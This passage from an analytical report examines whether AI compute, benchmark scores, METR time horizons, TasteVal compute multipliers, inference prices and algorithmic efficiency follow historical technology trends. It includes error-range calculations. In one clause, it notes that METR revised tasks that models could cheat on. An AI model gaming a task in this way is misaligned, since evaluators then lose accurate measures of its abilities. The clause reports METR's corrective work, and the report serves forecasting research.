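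Repeated delays, by contrast, lower the growth rate. Amodei also proposed legislation that would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose developers increase the size of their training runs tenfold with each generation, which takes 17 months at the current rate. If a rule added 90 days to every generation, growth would fall from fivefold to about fourfold a year. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block training runs, which could stop growth in the largest runs for as long as officials used that power. Chip sales might continue, since companies also use chips to run existing models.

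The historical data offer no base rate for political decisions to slow a technology down because it might be dangerous. AI Impacts suggested non-technical causes for some of its plateaus, such as war and cheap fuel, but none of them was a decision of this kind. A hazard rate estimated from technologies like tractors and bridges therefore leaves out the political risk, which makes an early break in the trend more likely than the economic calculations alone imply.

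### Which precedents fit which part

The unit costs in the Santa Fe database are the relevant comparison for chip performance per dollar. An increase of 49 percent a year means that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 33 percent a year, within the range of 30 to 44 percent for the database's electronic hardware. The hindcasts support extending such a trend for about ten years, with wide error margins. The two early breaks in Moore's law gave a hazard of roughly 6 percent a year for a lasting change of rate. At that hazard, a quarter of trends change rate within 5 years and three quarters within 23. The AI Impacts catalogue gives a 4 percent hazard for a complete stop, at which a quarter of trends stop within 7 years and three quarters within 35. Both hazards are rough. Epoch AI's prices also include Nvidia's high profit margins, so competition could change the trend without any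 change in technology.

Spending on AI computing power looks more like the budgets for particle accelerators, except that customers pay for some of it. No hazard rate covers this spending, so estimates of how long its growth can last have to rely mostly on the ceiling calculation. Total computing power depends on both spending and chip progress, so its current growth rate will last only until one of them slows, unless faster progress in chips makes up for slower growth in spending, as it did in 2025.

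| Component | Closest precedent | Remaining time at about the current rate | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Unit costs of electronic hardware | 5 to 23 years | Probably slower improvement |
| Spending on AI hardware | Accelerator budgets, with paying customers | 1 to 5 years | Growth closer to that of the economy |
| Computing power of chips sold | A mixture of the two | 1 to 5 years | Doubling every 1.5 to 2.5 years |
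| Frontier training runs | A mixture, plus a rising share of all chips | 1 to 5 years | Growth limited by the total supply of chips |

The three shorter ranges are judgements that draw on the calculations above, not statistical intervals. In these ranges, the current growth rates end between late 2027 and the end of 2031. A financial crisis or a binding pause could end them sooner, and very fast economic growth could make them last longer.

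Performance per dollar improves by about half each year, so spending on chips would have to fall by about a third in a single year to stop growth in the computing power sold. Even then, the world's total computing power would keep growing as long as new chips added more than owners retired.

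## Do AI capability measures behave like historical performance curves?

Most AI forecasts are about capability, meaning what the finished systems can do. Capability is much harder to measure than computing power, which is only an input. Farmer and Lafond could pool their 53 series because nearly all of them tracked a fixed unit on a scale with no ceiling, usually for more than ten years. Every common measure of AI capability lacks at least one of these features.

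| Measure | Fixed unit? | Ceiling? | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage score on a benchmark | Yes, while the test stays the same | Yes, at 100 percent | 8 months for ARC-AGI-3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No, it joins many tests | No | About 2 years at the latest slope |
| METR's time horizon | Partly, because the tasks change | Only when the tasks become too easy | 7 years, with a change of tasks |
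| Price of a fixed score | Mostly | No | Under 2 years in the most detailed data |

### Percentages and a joined index

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 100 percent score can't rise, even if the next model is much better.

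A bounded score flattens near the top even if the ability behind it grows steadily. Researchers often correct for this by converting a score p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the step from 50 to 73 percent is about as large as the step from 90 to 96 percent. But a perfect score has an infinite logit, so the conversion doesn't help once a model has solved the test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling on individual benchmark scores by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, using models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link old benchmarks to new ones. The index is therefore a trend stitched together from successive metrics, though those metrics overlap.

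In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 5 points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Five points equal a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, so this was a small step compared with the jumps AI Impacts catalogued. Two models are too few to show that the rate has changed.

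More evidence of a change in slope comes from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Data from the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

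Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all such slopes. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. The shape of the index's curve, straight or bent, therefore doesn't prove whether progress is steady or has changed speed.

A high score may also be weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

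### Tasks measured in human time

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to understand, the working time of a human expert. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it by timing people on software and research tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted the curve

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 70 percent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 30 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

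The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times used to measure difficulty are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

In the original data, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the tasks and found faster growth in recent years. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks a model could cheat on.

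| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the original estimates for models released before 2023, and METR calls this longer trend "stitched". The recent rates changed much more. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, whereas doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

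Much of the extra growth since 2023 came from remeasuring the same models. The revised tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320, so the ratio between them rose from 54 to 91. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers them an improvement, but they also changed the scale on which models are measured.

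METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the revised tasks as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits one of Cotra's forecasts. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance of less than about 40. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

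The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's estimated horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose revised horizon was 5.3 hours. Doubling every 196 days would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have given nearly 10. Both are inside the interval, so we can't tell from this measurement which rate was right.

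In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still followed an exponential trend. The models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

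### Is an hour always worth the same?

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every human time in the data were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the trend would be just as steep. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their shorter times would make the long tasks look easier than they are, which would distort the trend as well.

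Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time-horizon scale is also uneven. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

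The easy stretch could explain part of the faster growth since 2024. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, so the best models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. But it can't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes to about 12 hours in the following year, doubling every 3.4 months. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 would mean a doubling every five months.

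More spending on training may also have contributed to the fast growth. Developers have recently put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. It would then end the way other spending-driven trends do.

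### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 record-setting models in the original data, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell in June 2025.

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. When the fit is in minutes, the same percentage error counts for much more if the horizon is long. A curve that gives double GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes has a squared error of 29, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10 percent has a squared error of about 300. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few models. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR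 had not chosen its curve to minimise that quantity. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

They also gave a reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, capability is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. "Base" is the ability a model has without step-by-step reasoning, "reasoning" is what training in such reasoning adds, and each follows its own S-curve. While both grow exponentially, their growth rates roughly add up. When the first levels off, the second can keep the total growing. Once both have levelled off, growth stops unless developers find a third technology.

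The estimated turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues suggest that base ability levelled off because larger training runs had become too expensive. Epoch AI's data show no pause in the growth of training runs, though the data are sparse after early 2025. The two-part model's forecast was close to METR's trend until about July 2026, then plateaued.

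The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here was around June 2025. METR's original estimates put the best models at that time between 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 289 minutes on the original tasks. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and even the bottom of its interval was well above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks this first among trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten.

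The two-part model is harder to judge because it allowed for fast growth until mid-2026. The record scores on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 and the continued exponential growth in METR's update are evidence against a plateau in the second half of the year, but they don't refute the broader claim that progress depends on new methods arriving in time. Ge and colleagues also said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast.

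### Testing for a break

Forecasters can also test directly whether a trend has changed speed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for the ability to design machine-learning experiments and interpret their results. In each of eight tasks, the model proposes experiments, and the same separate AI system always writes and runs the code. Human experts did the tasks under the same conditions. A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half the expert's computing time.

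Jaffe and Sherburn measured 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when released. Two lines joined at a break always fit at least as well as one line, and trying many break dates makes a good fit by chance more likely. They therefore used a test that accounts for this search and is designed for a break at an unknown date. The test placed the break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. If there were no real break, a result this strong would occur less than one time in a thousand.

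| | Doubling time of the compute multiplier | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 months |
| After the break | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 months |

To get the intervals, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis on random resamples of the tasks and runs, choosing the break date afresh each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty about when the break came. The method is sound, but it can't make up for having only eight tasks and less than a year of data after the break.

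The sharp acceleration also depends on the metric. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the same models' final scores on the same tasks with experts' final scores, regardless of computing time, and found no significant break (p = 0.12). On that measure, the models' performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

TasteVal also supports Lewis's point about unequal units. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before the break and has doubled with every 4.6 points since, so a point on the index has not represented a constant ratio of improvement in this skill.

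Results also fell when the tasks were less tidy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell to between 40 and 49 percent of their normal values. The multipliers fell by similar proportions for the newer and older models, so this gave no evidence that the growth rate differs on messier work. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant.

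### The price of a fixed score

The closest match to unit cost is the price of getting a given score on a given benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined Epoch AI's benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of price at a constant score. It plays the same role as the drift in Moore's law. The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, so it allows for newer models that charge less per word but produce many more words.

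| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90 percent interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5 months |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 5.4 months |

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a similar estimate, with prices falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, took ten months to halve in price. The software estimate is much weaker than the other two because it uses only 13 observations and its interval includes rising prices.

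The choice of models affects these estimates, much as the choice of technologies did in the cost databases. The table excludes models that were both more expensive and lower-scoring than an earlier one. With all models included, the falls are 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. The restricted sample is reasonable for buyers, who can ignore the excluded models, but it overstates the progress of a typical model.

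No single rate applies at every level of performance either. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In one very fast case cited by Epoch AI, the price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, far faster than Epoch AI's average.

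These are also prices rather than costs, so they include profit margins. To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep margins low. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond. When they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data.

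Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond with higher prices, though much less on the other two benchmarks. The GPQA-Diamond result comes from the 53 observations in their restricted sample, and controlling for price made no difference among the seven record-setting models alone.

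The best scores can rise over time because of higher spending as well as better technology, as record accelerator energies did. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index don't hold the cost of running a model constant, so their trends may also partly reflect higher spending.

### Efficiency gains from a few changes

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a model, and forecasters often assume a steady rate of improvement. Some of the same researchers tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing power it needed to match its original performance.

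Most of the innovations tested gave less than a twofold gain. Combined, the changes gave a measured gain of 7.9 times over an older design, the LSTM, which is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

The missing gains seem to have come from changes that improve efficiency more at larger scale. The transformer design was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at the lower level of performance tested, and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10²² operations puts the advantage of early transformers at 352-fold. That amount of computing was the trend value for notable models in 2023, far below the largest training runs of that year. A better division of computing power between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6.

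These factors multiply to roughly 3,400; the earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and Chinchilla scaling for another 16 percent. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

If this account is right, most of the measured gain in efficiency came from two changes whose benefit grew with the size of training runs. The smooth yearly rate would then partly reflect growth in computing power rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If computing power grew more slowly, efficiency would too.

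The measured rate also depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to them is zero. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, so it can't show whether recent gains were equally concentrated.

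### What an error range would require

Farmer and Lafond's error ranges come from a random-walk formula. Using it requires yearly values of one metric in a fixed unit, and many similar series to estimate how strongly shocks persist. No comparable set of series exists for AI capability.

METR's revised tasks give only three yearly changes in the best model's horizon, if we start with GPT-4 and end with Opus 4.6.

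| Date | Longest horizon | Change in natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| March 2024 | 3.6 minutes | 0.03 |
| Early March 2025 | 60 minutes | 2.8 |
| Early March 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.5 |

The average yearly change is 1.8 and the volatility is about 1.5, compared with 0.50 and 0.24 for transistors. We have only three yearly changes, and with so few, Farmer and Lafond's correction for uncertain volatility makes the expected squared error infinite, so we can't calculate an error range from these data.

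Adding the models from before 2023 gives about seven yearly changes, but it combines two sets of tasks and relies on only three early models. If we accept that combination, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives a central forecast of 13-fold growth in two years. We assume a volatility of 1.0, which is about what Farmer and Lafond's relationship between volatility and speed implies for such a fast trend. With correlated shocks, the range within one standard deviation of the forecast is then about 2-fold to 90-fold.

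Price data use a better unit but cover an even shorter period. *The Price of Progress* covers 19 months, which contain only one full yearly change, too few to estimate volatility. A forecaster would have to base the volatility on other technologies. For a five-year forecast with independent shocks, the volatility of transistors gives a typical error of a factor of about 4. The volatility obtained by extending Farmer and Lafond's relationship to a price that falls 5.3-fold a year gives a factor of more than 1,000.

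The formula gives a finite error only with at least four yearly price changes, and reaching four would take three more years of prices for the same score. By then, few companies may still sell models that score so low.
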